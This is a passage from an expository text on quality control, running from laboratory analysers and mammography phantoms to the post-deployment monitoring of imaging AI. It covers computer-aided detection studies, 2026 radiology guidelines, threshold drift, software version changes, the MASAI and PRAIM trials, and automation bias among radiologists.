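The lines on a control chart show what is normal for the analyser, which may not be good enough for patients. A very imprecise test has wide limits and can stay inside them for years. Laboratories therefore also set an *allowable error*, the largest error that would not affect a medical decision, and compare the test's performance with it:

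sigma = (allowable error − |bias|) / imprecision

All three figures are percentages, and imprecision is the coefficient of variation. If the allowable error is 10%, the bias 2% and the imprecision 2%, sigma is (10 − 2) / 2 = 4, which means the average result is four standard deviations from the nearer edge of the allowable range.

Sigma shows how far a test can drift before it endangers patients, and so how sensitive the checks need to be. By one common definition, a shift is critical when it puts 5% of results outside the allowable error. This happens when the average is 1.65 SD from the edge, so the critical shift is sigma − 1.65. The table shows how often a 3 SD limit with two controls would catch a shift of that size in a single run.

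| Sigma | Critical shift | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 SD | 10% |
| 4 | 2.35 SD | 45% |
| 6 | 4.35 SD | 99% |

In *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues, 2021), French laboratory societies set targets of more than 90% detection and less than 5% false rejection. A six-sigma test meets both with the simplest rule. For the four-sigma test, the 3 SD limit detects too little, and a 2 SD limit detects 87% but rejects 9% of good runs. Four controls with a 2.5 SD limit would just meet both targets but would use twice as many control samples, so the worst-performing tests need the most checking.

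The metric's weak point is that someone has to choose the allowable error. If the laboratory in the example chose 8% instead of 10%, sigma would fall from 4 to 3 even though the analyser had not changed. Gruber and colleagues note that no generally accepted values exist. Ideally the values would come from studies of how errors affect patients, but such studies cover only a few tests. Most laboratories base them on the natural variation within healthy people or the best performance current methods achieve.

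### What scheduled controls miss

A control shows only how the analyser is working when staff run it. If a clot partly blocks the sampling needle at ten in the morning and washes out by noon, the controls at eight o'clock that morning and the next will both be normal. Electronic noise and poor cleaning can cause similar brief faults. No Westgard rule can catch a fault that begins and ends between controls. About half of the laboratories in the worldwide surveys ran controls once a day.

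A lasting fault will still be present at the next control, but the laboratory may report many affected results before a control detects it. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 patients between control runs and the analyser shifts by 2 SD halfway through. With a 29% chance of detection per run, an alarm takes 3.4 runs on average, by which time the laboratory has reported nearly 600 affected results. More frequent controls reduce this number but cost money. Critics of the standard system, cited by Gruber and colleagues, argue that controls account for up to 35% of all measurements, while laboratories reject fewer than 1% of runs.

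According to *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data*, gradual reagent decay or hardware wear can stay below the detection threshold for long periods. Some laboratories also update the chart's mean as new results arrive, so a slow drift shifts the mean too. Giannoli and colleagues require a laboratory that changes the mean to look for a cause first, and to check against other laboratories that the new level is not wrong.

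### Patient results as a running check

Between controls, a busy laboratory can also use its patients' results to check for drift. One patient's sodium may be high or low, but the average across many patients should hardly change from day to day. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* traces the idea to Hoffmann and Waid, who proposed an "average of normals" in 1965. Modern software discards extreme values and recalculates the average after each patient. The method costs little, and because the samples are real blood, commutability is not a problem.

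How well patient averages reveal drift depends on how much patients differ from each other. Suppose the standard deviation (SD) of patients' results is three times that of repeated measurements of one sample. The average of 36 patients then has a standard error of half a measurement SD, so a shift of two measurement SDs moves the average by four standard errors, which is easy to see. If the patзients' SD is 15 times the measurement SD, the laboratory needs 900 patients for the same sensitivity. The method therefore suits substances that the body controls tightly, such as sodium and calcium.

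The average can also change because the mix of patients has changed. A morning of samples from a dialysis unit may shift it as a faulty analyser would, so Giannoli and colleagues recommend leaving such departments out. They also warn against using a normal patient average to overrule a failed control. A steady average doesn't show whether the results are accurate, since nobody knows the patients' true values. Only 14% of laboratories in the 2021 survey used moving averages.

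Patient results can reveal a shift that routine controls miss. In *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a test for an antibody linked to thyroid disease at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. The laboratory ran two controls twice a day, applied three Westgard rules, and compared each new batch of reagent with the old one on samples from ten patients. From June 2024 the share of positive results rose sharply, although the controls stayed within limits and the batch comparison had shown no problem. Among people having routine health checks, most of them apparently healthy, the share rose from the usual 11% to 30% in June and 52.5% in July. The laboratory had reported roughly 3,300 more positives in this group than the usual rate would have produced.

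The reagent batch contained small clots that were hard to see, and its vials differed from one another. A control measured with a good vial would pass while patients tested with a bad one got false results. The laboratory replaced the batch, recalled reports and retested patients.

Ma and colleagues calculated the alarm limits afterwards, from earlier months when the positive rate was steady. The limit for health checks was 17.8%, so daily monitoring would very probably have raised an alarm in June. But we cannot tell from one known failure how many false alarms the same limits would cause in a normal year.

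### Proficiency testing

All these checks compare the analyser with its own past, so they cannot reveal an error that was there from the start. To find such an error, a laboratory needs samples from outside. In *proficiency testing*, also known as external quality assessment, an organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories without telling them the values. Each laboratory reports its results, and the organisation shows it how far off it was. Ricós and colleagues consider it essential to withhold the values. Staff who know the target can keep repeating a measurement until it looks right, even without meaning to cheat.

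A laboratory's score depends on what its result is compared with. If it reports 5.3 for a glucose sample, and laboratories with the same analyser also average 5.3, its score against this *peer group* is perfect. But if a reference method gives 5.0, the group is reading 6% high on average. Peer comparison can identify a laboratory that runs its analyser badly. Only comparison with a reference value can show that the analyser's design or calibration is at fault, and then only if the sample is commutable, meaning that it behaves like a patient sample under both methods.

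Proficiency samples arrive too rarely to catch a fault that began yesterday. They are most useful alongside daily controls, which can show that an analyser has not drifted since the last outside test found it accurate.

### Phantoms and the mammography law

Imaging departments check their machines for drift with a *phantom*, an object with known contents that stands in for the body. The standard phantom for film mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, was a plastic block about as thick as an average compressed breast. It contained 16 test objects: six fibres, five groups of specks like the calcium deposits that can indicate cancer, and five lumps of different sizes. A machine passed if a person looking at the image could see at least four fibres, three groups of specks and three lumps.

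As Mourad of the FDA explained in *Recent Inspection Results*, a film image depends not only on the X-ray tube but also on the darkroom, the developing machine and the plate that records the X-rays, and a fault in any of them can spoil it. A failed phantom image therefore does not identify which part is at fault.

In the United States, the technologist who takes the mammograms usually images the phantom too. Current federal regulations (eCFR) require this at least weekly for film systems. Digital systems follow the manufacturer's programme or an approved alternative, the American College of Radiology's *Digital Mammography Quality Control Manual* (2018), which also calls for a weekly phantom image. If the image fails, staff must fix the problem before they examine anyone else with the faulty equipment. The manual recommends that one technologist do the tests, because rotating the job would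 add variation unrelated to the machine. According to the manual, staff may notice an abrupt loss of quality in their daily work, but detecting gradual changes requires regular testing. Once a year, a medical physicist repeats the phantom test along with many others, using a radiation meter whose calibration must be traceable to a national standard.

These checks were once voluntary. The College, a professional association of radiologists, started an accreditation programme in 1987, but fewer than half of American mammography units had met its requirements when Congress made accreditation compulsory in the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. From October 1994, a facility could not legally take mammograms without a certificate, which it had to renew every three years. Each year it also needed a physicist's survey and a government inspection that included a phantom test.

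The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Mammography Services* (1997) that 11% of facilities tested in 1992 failed the phantom test, compared with 2% in the inspections from 1995 to 1997. The scoring standards were almost identical, so the images very probably did improve. How much of this was due to the law is less certain, because scores had already been rising under the voluntary programme and there was no comparison group. But the law clearly reached facilities that had needed help. About 35% of the units that applied to the College in the first ten months failed at the first attempt, and almost all of these passed after making improvements.

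### Problems with the phantom test

A phantom check depends on the judgment of the people who score the images. GAO's *FDA's Mammography Inspections* (1997) found that inspectors scored images under each facility's own viewing conditions, and that inspectors differed in experience. Two of the eight states the auditors visited had added safeguards, such as standard viewing boxes or a second reader. The FDA did not know how much these differences affected the results.

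In 1995, a state inspector cited a large mobile service, which took more than 20,000 mammograms a year in five states, for several problems. An FDA inspector found many violations on a second visit. Four reviewers at FDA headquarters then looked at the same phantom images and found fewer violations than either inspector, but confirmed serious faults with the large image plate, used for women with larger breasts. The rules required a test only of the plate a facility used most, normally the small one. A facility could therefore pass even if its images of women with larger breasts were poor, much as an oximeter can have good overall accuracy but be inaccurate for patients with dark skin.

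The FDA did not close the service on this evidence. It regarded a failed phantom as an early warning, and cited College data in which failed phantom images coincided with failed mammograms only about 24% of the time. Small reviews of mammograms from four of the service's five units had also found them acceptable. But in 1996 the College examined 28 sets of mammograms from all five units and judged most of them unacceptable. The service then stopped work, more than a year after the first serious findings, until its technologists and radiologist had received more training.

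Some facilities also skipped the weekly test or ignored the result. Mourad reported in 2002 that inspectors were still citing hundreds of facilities a year for missing or failed checks of the phantom or the film developer, although the number was falling.

Better phantom images should help radiologists find cancers earlier, but GAO could not establish that they had. There was no agreed measure of how accurately radiologists read mammograms, and no comparable data on cancers found before and after the law. GAO's 1998 testimony, *Mammography Quality Standards Act*, reached the same conclusion. Some experts wanted radiologists to take proficiency tests, because studies had found that they often disagreed about the same mammogram. The FDA thought such tests too difficult and costly, and preferred that facilities monitor themselves. Facilities must now calculate every year how many cancers each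 radiologist finds and how many of the women with positive mammograms turn out to have cancer. Compulsory testing is uncommon in Europe too. *From Standard Establishment to Precision Intelligence* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 251 breast radiologists in 34 European countries, fewer than a third of whom had to take regular performance tests.

### Where the remaining errors are

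The phantom test cannot detect errors in positioning the patient, because it uses a plastic block that a technologist can place correctly every time. A patient is much harder to position, and if part of the breast lies outside the image, no radiologist can find a cancer there.

By 2015, poor positioning was the main reason mammography units failed accreditation. The FDA's *Poor Positioning Responsible For Most Clinical Image Deficiencies, Failures* reports that it caused 79% of failures among units the College reviewed that year. Of the mammograms that were deficient at the first attempt, 92% had poor positioning. The FDA also cites a 2002 study in which mammography detected 84.4% of cancers when positioning was adequate and 66.3% when it was not. That gap is large enough to matter, though some of it may come from patients who are hard to position and whose cancers are also hard to see.

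Positioning probably came to account for a larger share of failures because errors that the phantom could detect became rarer, while errors it could not detect remained. The larger share does not show that controlling the machines pushed errors onto the staff. Positioning was already the most common fault in an earlier round of College reviews, in which 44% of 2,341 units failed their first evaluation, according to AuntMinnie's *Poor breast positioning thwarts mammo accreditation*. Its share can also grow when the number of positioning errors stays the same. Suppose 60 units in a thousand fail because of the machine and 40 because of positioning. If better quality control cuts the machine failures to 10, positioning goes from 40% of failures to 80%, although technologists make as many mistakes as before.

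A clean record on routine checks is poor evidence that the whole process is working. A radiologist who trusts a mammogram because the machine passed that week's phantom test has good evidence about the machine but none about how the technologist positioned the patient. Finding errors that the phantom test misses requires looking at real mammograms.

In 2017, FDA inspectors began asking whether each facility regularly reviewed its patients' images and corrected poor ones. An FDA official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that equipment was "not usually the issue" any more. In the first half of that year, 44% of inspected facilities fell short on at least one of the six new questions. Du and colleagues cite evidence that structured reviews improved quality control, but also that technologists took more extra images at screening after the programme began.

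## Quality assurance for AI that reads medical images

A phantom, a test object imaged in place of a breast, can show that a mammography machine still produces good images, but not that anyone reads them well. Software that helps radiologists read mammograms has been on the market since 1998, and American clinics adopted it long before large studies had measured its effect in everyday use. Radiologists' organisations now want hospitals to check its successor, AI, much as laboratories check their analysers.

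### Computer-aided detection

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks patterns on a mammogram that resemble cancer, and the radiologist decides whether each mark needs follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how quickly CAD spread. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

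The early evidence for CAD came from laboratory studies that counted how many cancers the software marked in selected sets of mammograms. Real screening differs because cancer is rare. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists would have to dismiss those false marks and still act on the mark that showed the extra cancer.

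Records of 429,345 mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 cover 43 facilities in three American states, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during those years. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. The number of cancers found barely changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the mammograms taken after adoption were of women with cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

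Those facilities were new to CAD and mostly used film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with CAD does not explain them.

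Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This comparison removes differences between radiologists, but it covers only a subgroup, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution. As a plausible cause, they cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it, an omission error.

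*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reported a more favourable result from an English trial of 31,057 women. In Britain, two people normally read each screening mammogram. The trial compared this with one reader using CAD, and the two methods found virtually the same number of cancers. Since two readers usually find more small cancers than one, CAD probably helped the single reader. The American studies found no such benefit in ordinary practice. By the time Lehman and colleagues published, CAD had been on the market for 17 years and most American clinics were using it.

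### What the 2026 guidelines ask of a department

The American College of Radiology and the UK's Royal College of Radiologists both published detailed guidelines for imaging AI in 2026. The American College wrote the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It excludes AI inside the scanner, so it does not apply to the networks that reconstruct low-dose CT images. The Royal College wrote *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* for departments in the National Health Service (NHS).

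**Responsibility.** The American College recommends a governance group that includes at least one physician qualified to read the images without the AI. The group chooses tools, tests them, monitors them and withdraws them when necessary. To keep the group impartial, a clinician who wants a new tool applies to it but does not sit on it, and developers take no part in decisions about their own products. Under the British guidance, each department should name one person responsible for monitoring.

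A department cannot investigate a change in performance unless it knows which software it was running at the time. Since October 2024, British law has required a register of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The register must list the company, the brand, the current version, the year the department installed the product, and the year it installed that version. The American College of Radiology suggests recording much more, including the intended purpose, test results, training logs and rules about which scans go to the AI.

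An AI tool can fail because it never analyses a scan. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists describes an illustrative case in which a hospital used AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child arrived with bleeding in the brain. The radiographer noticed the abnormality but did not alert anyone, assuming that the AI would. The tool was designed only for adults and did not analyse the scan, which waited for several hours. The department then changed its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list. Such gaps may be common. The guidance cites a study in which 41% of AI devices had unclear suitability for children.

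**Local acceptance test.** The American College wants local experts to evaluate a tool on the department's own data before it goes into general use. They should agree beforehand on what counts as acceptable, and set separate standards for relevant patient groups. They can run the test in *shadow mode*, in which the AI reads real scans but clinicians do not see its results.

The British guidance gives a protocol for pneumothorax, a collection of air around the lung that can make it collapse. Auditors compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports, and experts re-examine the images where the two disagree. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The radiologists report 90 of them, and the AI flags 85 of those and five that the radiologists missed. The audit confirms 95 cases. The *enhanced detection rate*, the share of confirmed cases that only the AI caught, is 5/95, or about 5%. The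 AI's sensitivity appears to be 90/95, or about 95%, but it is actually 90%, because the audit doesn't count the five patients whom both the AI and the radiologists missed.

The British guidance divides monitoring into people, process and product. "People" covers whether staff use the AI as intended, "process" whether it receives the right scans and returns results promptly, and "product" whether its findings are accurate. To judge accuracy, a department should compare the findings with pathology or the patient's outcome where possible, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or later scans. The American College also suggests tracking how often radiologists override the AI, which can reveal a poor tool or a user who needs more training.

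Neither body sets a general alarm limit like those on a laboratory's control chart. The Royal College leaves the limits to each department and gives an example in which disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. That rise could be chance if each audit covers 100 cases, but almost certainly is not if each covers 1,000. In its announcement of the guideline, the American College of Radiology (2026) tells sites to "define stop rules", but the guideline itself gives no level at which a department should switch a tool off.

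**Reporting faults.** A rare fault may appear only once in any one hospital, so hospitals need to pool their reports. The Royal College tells departments to report incidents to the UK's medical devices regulator whether or not the vendor does, including near misses and errors that affected a diagnosis. The College also keeps a registry of which hospitals use which tools, so that a department with a problem can find others to ask. The American College recommends reviewing possible AI-related harm in the meetings where radiologists already discuss errors.

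### The Assess-AI registry

In November 2024 the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. A hospital sends the AI's outputs and the matching reports, with patients' identities removed. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the registry calculates how often the AI's result agrees with that diagnosis. Each hospital can compare its figures with those of other hospitals using AI for the same task, and can look up the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. The tasks include finding bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and fractures of the neck.

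Comparing hospitals by how often their radiologists agree with an AI resembles proficiency testing, except that each hospital has different patients instead of identical samples, and nobody supplies the right answers. The radiologists may also have seen the AI's output before writing their reports. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and radiologists always accept its right answers, agreement is 90% when they reject every wrong answer and 95% when they accept half of them. The hospital with more automation bias therefore gets the better score. Agreement can still be useful for spotting a sudden change, but high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless radiologists read the scans first without the AI.

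When the College described its progress to the trade magazine Radiology Business, only four health systems were fully connected to Assess-AI, according to *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. ARCH-AI, the College's voluntary recognition programme, had 22 health systems with 965 facilities. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, ARCH-AI recognises organisations that attest to having the recommended practices. Attestation is a weaker check than the annual inspections under the mammography law.

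Most of these steps rest on expert consensus. The Royal College's panel revised its guidance after a public consultation drew 129 comments, and the American College's document went through internal review and a council vote. Local testing and monitoring have stronger support because they have caught real faults. But neither guideline includes evidence that patients do better in departments that follow the steps.

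Policy is moving ahead of that evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. commission publishes blueprint for regulating AI in healthcare* reports that a national commission wants AI devices monitored continuously for as long as hospitals use them, though the government has not yet responded. Many users may not be ready, since only 29% of the hospitals, departments and clinicians that use medical AI consider themselves familiar with the European Union's rules on devices and their surveillance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*.

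### A decision threshold that no longer fitted

The best evidence for local testing comes from a British study of Google's mammography AI. The system scores each case, and a threshold determines which women it recommends recalling for more tests. A team from Google, the NHS and several universities first ran it on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). It caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. A hospital could reasonably have bought the system on these results.

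The researchers then ran the AI in shadow mode on 9,266 women at 12 London sites in two of the same services. They had set each service's threshold using historical data. After about two weeks, they found that the AI's recall rate was more than twice the first reader's at both services, so they raised both thresholds.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reader, first period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
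| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, second period | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The target was for the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold met this target at the first service, but at the second the AI's rate was still 5.3 points higher.

The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue. A standard measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than one without. It was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. The scores still put cases in nearly the right order, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. A new cut-off corrects this much as recalibration corrects an analyser whose readings have all shifted upwards. Kelly and colleagues expect this to work for moderate shifts, but say that large changes in the images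 may require retraining the AI.

They trace the shift to several changes between 2016, when the old mammograms were taken, and the run in 2023 and 2024. The services had newer machines, human readers had become more cautious about recalling women, and the mix of patients had changed. The old data already contained a warning, because the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. But the newer model produced only 4,692 of the images, so it barely affected the overall result.

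Two weeks of data can reveal a large shift in recalls but not whether the AI is missing cancers. The entire London run included only 73 cancers found at screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 such cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of patients. A fall in sensitivity among one ethnic group could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than a rise in recalls. Adjusting the threshold to reach a target recall rate is also risky, because the rate alone does not show whether any of the women no longer recalled had cancer.

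### Updates to the AI and to the scanner

Even a careful local test can become outdated when the imaging equipment changes. The Royal College describes a breast screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all examinations, after a routine upgrade to the mammography machine's software changed the contrast and processing of the images. A new threshold brought the recall rate back to normal while keeping the AI's sensitivity high.

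Updates to the AI can have less obvious effects. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography AI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10 (highest risk). Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 87.1% scored 10 with the old version (1.7) and 93.5% with the new one (2.1), while the share of all examinations scoring 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

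By contrast, the total barely changed for *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening examination has missed them or before the next one is due. The old version gave a score of 10 to 90 of the 200 interval cancers, and the new version gave it to 89. Between versions, 23 cancers rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. The new version also gave a 10 to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake, 31.4% compared with 25.2%. Its scores matched radiologists' judgments more often, both when the radiologists were right and when they were wrong. A hospital that wants AI to catch what its radiologists miss would therefore learn little from the improvement in the first figure.

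Eleven of the cancers found at screening no longer scored 10 after the update, and in three of these both radiologists had judged the mammogram at least moderately suspicious. A department that checked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss these new errors. It could detect them by running each new version on a fixed set of images with known diagnoses, much as a laboratory uses a control sample. But a fixed set cannot reveal the effect of a new scanner, because its images came from the old one. To detect that effect, the department needs current patients' scans, and then has to separate changes in the scanner from changes in the patients.

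The labels stored with each scan may not be enough to do this. In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (June 2026) tested an AI that finds and measures lung nodules on pairs of CT images reconstructed from the same raw scan, one with a smooth setting and one with a sharp setting. The AI found the nodules with similar confidence in both, but its measurements differed by 0.27 mm on average. This was enough to move eight of 155 nodules into a different size category, which can change whether and when a patient has another scan. In a larger set, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category. Simulated noise, like that in a low-dose scan, lowered the AI's confidence that small nodules were there but did not change their measured size.

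Soliman also examined phantom scans processed with two different reconstruction methods. The file field meant to describe the reconstruction read "STANDARD" for both, but a simple analysis of pixel features such as noise and sharpness could distinguish them almost perfectly. Soliman argues that a registry such as Assess-AI can detect a drop in performance but cannot show whether the scanner caused it. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI* page, the registry does track equipment, protocols and software versions. This would catch many changes, but not one that leaves the recorded settings the same.

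The study used only one AI, and the clearest case of identical labels came from the phantom rather than from the patients whose nodules changed category. It did not show that noise made the AI miss many nodules. The study supports checking the images as well as the labels, but it does not show how often hidden changes in settings harm patients.

### Results under controlled use

The strongest evidence that AI can help in breast screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist in the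 AI group read the mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Interval cancers are the main measure because they show what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI met that criterion. The interval also includes no change and a modest increase, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%" is too strong. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure, and it may have been better.

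Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers and 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group, compared with 93 and 262 in the group without AI. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have become dangerous later, and finding them early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, but detecting them also raises sensitivity.

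The AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to an earlier analysis of the trial cited in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A health service short of radiologists would benefit considerably from getting similar results with much less work. But the trial tested Transpara 1.7, according to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026). This is the older version in the Norwegian comparison, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 has to assume that the trial's results carry over.

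*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where AI was in routine use with several safeguards. Radiologists had training in what the AI's outputs meant before they used it. The vendor, Vara, whose staff co-wrote the paper, monitored the predictions live. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal and classed 1.5% as highly suspicious. For the remaining 42% or so, its confidence was too low to give a prediction.

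The design also limited automation bias. When the AI rated a case suspicious, it warned the radiologist only after the radiologist had read the case without help and judged it normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

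The "normal" tags had no such protection, because radiologists could see them before reading. Among examinations the AI had tagged normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891. In the comparison group, where they reported without the AI software, they found 25 in 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The difference could have other explanations, since there were so few cancers and the groups were not randomly assigned, but it is what one would expect if the tag made some radiologists less careful.

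PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI, sometimes after seeing its tag. Some read the "normal" cases in Vara's software and switched to another program for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The unadjusted cancer detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Several alternative analyses agreed with the adjusted result, but none can fully replace random assignment. The study also did not yet have data on interval cancers. Vara updated its software ten times during the study, including three changes to the AI models, so the results cover several versions used under supervision rather than one fixed product.

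Neither study isolates the effect of quality assurance. MASAI compared screening with and without AI, and in PRAIM the training, live monitoring and withheld predictions came with the AI. Both had better results than CAD, which could be due to better software, a better division of work between the AI and the radiologist, closer supervision, or all of these. To measure what quality assurance adds, researchers would have to give many departments the same AI and randomly assign only some of them to local testing and monitoring.

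## Training users on how a tool fails

Radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study learned what the screening AI's outputs meant before they used it. Users can know what an output means without knowing when it is likely to be wrong or what a wrong one looks like. A department needs a list of the ways its tool fails before it can teach this.

### Making the list

Radiotherapy departments can build such a list through *failure mode and effects analysis*. Engineers first used the method on military equipment, and in 2016 a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended it for radiotherapy. A team of physicists, doctors and technologists lists what could go wrong at each step of treatment and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. *Severity* is how badly the failure would harm the patient, and *frequency* is how often it happens. *Detectability* is how likely it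 is to go unnoticed, so a score of 10 means that the failure is very hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores and usually deals with the highest products first.

Suppose a department that treats prostate cancer uses AI to outline nearby organs on the planning scan, so that the beams can avoid them. A doctor checks each outline. With invented scores, part of the list might look like this:

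| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rectum's outline is smooth but several millimetres too narrow | 6 | 6 | 8 | 288 |
| Streaks from a metal hip make the bladder's outline jagged | 4 | 7 | 2 | 56 |
| The software loads another patient's scan | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The narrow outline comes first because it looks smooth and plausible, so the doctor has no reason to check it more closely. It is neither the most severe failure nor the most frequent.

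The scores match the quantities in the rule for deciding when to check a result. Severity stands for the loss *L*, frequency for the chance of an error *p*, and detectability for 1 − *d*, the chance that a check misses the error. Their product is only a rough guide to the loss that remains after checking, because the scores are ranks. On many frequency scales each step about doubles the rate, so a failure scored 6 is about eight times as common as one scored 3. The product can also be low for a rare disaster, such as planning treatment on the wrong patient's scan, so a sensible team reviews the most severe failures separately.

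Training mainly makes a tool's errors easier to detect. A doctor who knows that the AI sometimes draws the rectum too narrow will look closely at that border, although the AI will make the mistake just as often.

A list of failures is harder to complete for an AI tool than for a machine with known parts. An engineer can work out what happens when a valve sticks, but not which scans a neural network will get wrong. The entries for an AI tool have to come from tests, audits and incident reports, so they cover only failures that someone has noticed. An update can also add new failures, as happened in the Norwegian comparison of two versions of a mammography AI.

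### Expert readers and wrong advice

An experiment with mammograms suggests how much harm wrong advice can do. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. A program suggested a category for each one. The radiologists believed it was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

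| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, but they got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice they were given was wrong.

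However, the columns compare different mammograms. The researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without AI for comparison, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 cases where the AI gave wrong advice were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. A higher error rate greatly increases the total harm. With 30% of suggestions wrong, an inexperienced reader in the experiment would be right about 62% of the time overall. With 5% wrong, the same reader would be right 77% of the time, if their accuracy on correct suggestions and their accuracy on wrong ones both stayed the same. But the high error rate does not necessarily exaggerate how often people follow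 a wrong suggestion, because readers who meet an error in every third or fourth case have more chances to become suspicious than readers who meet one in fifty.

In a smaller experiment that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment had only ten readers and far more AI errors than they would meet in ordinary work, but it compared the same people reading the same images.

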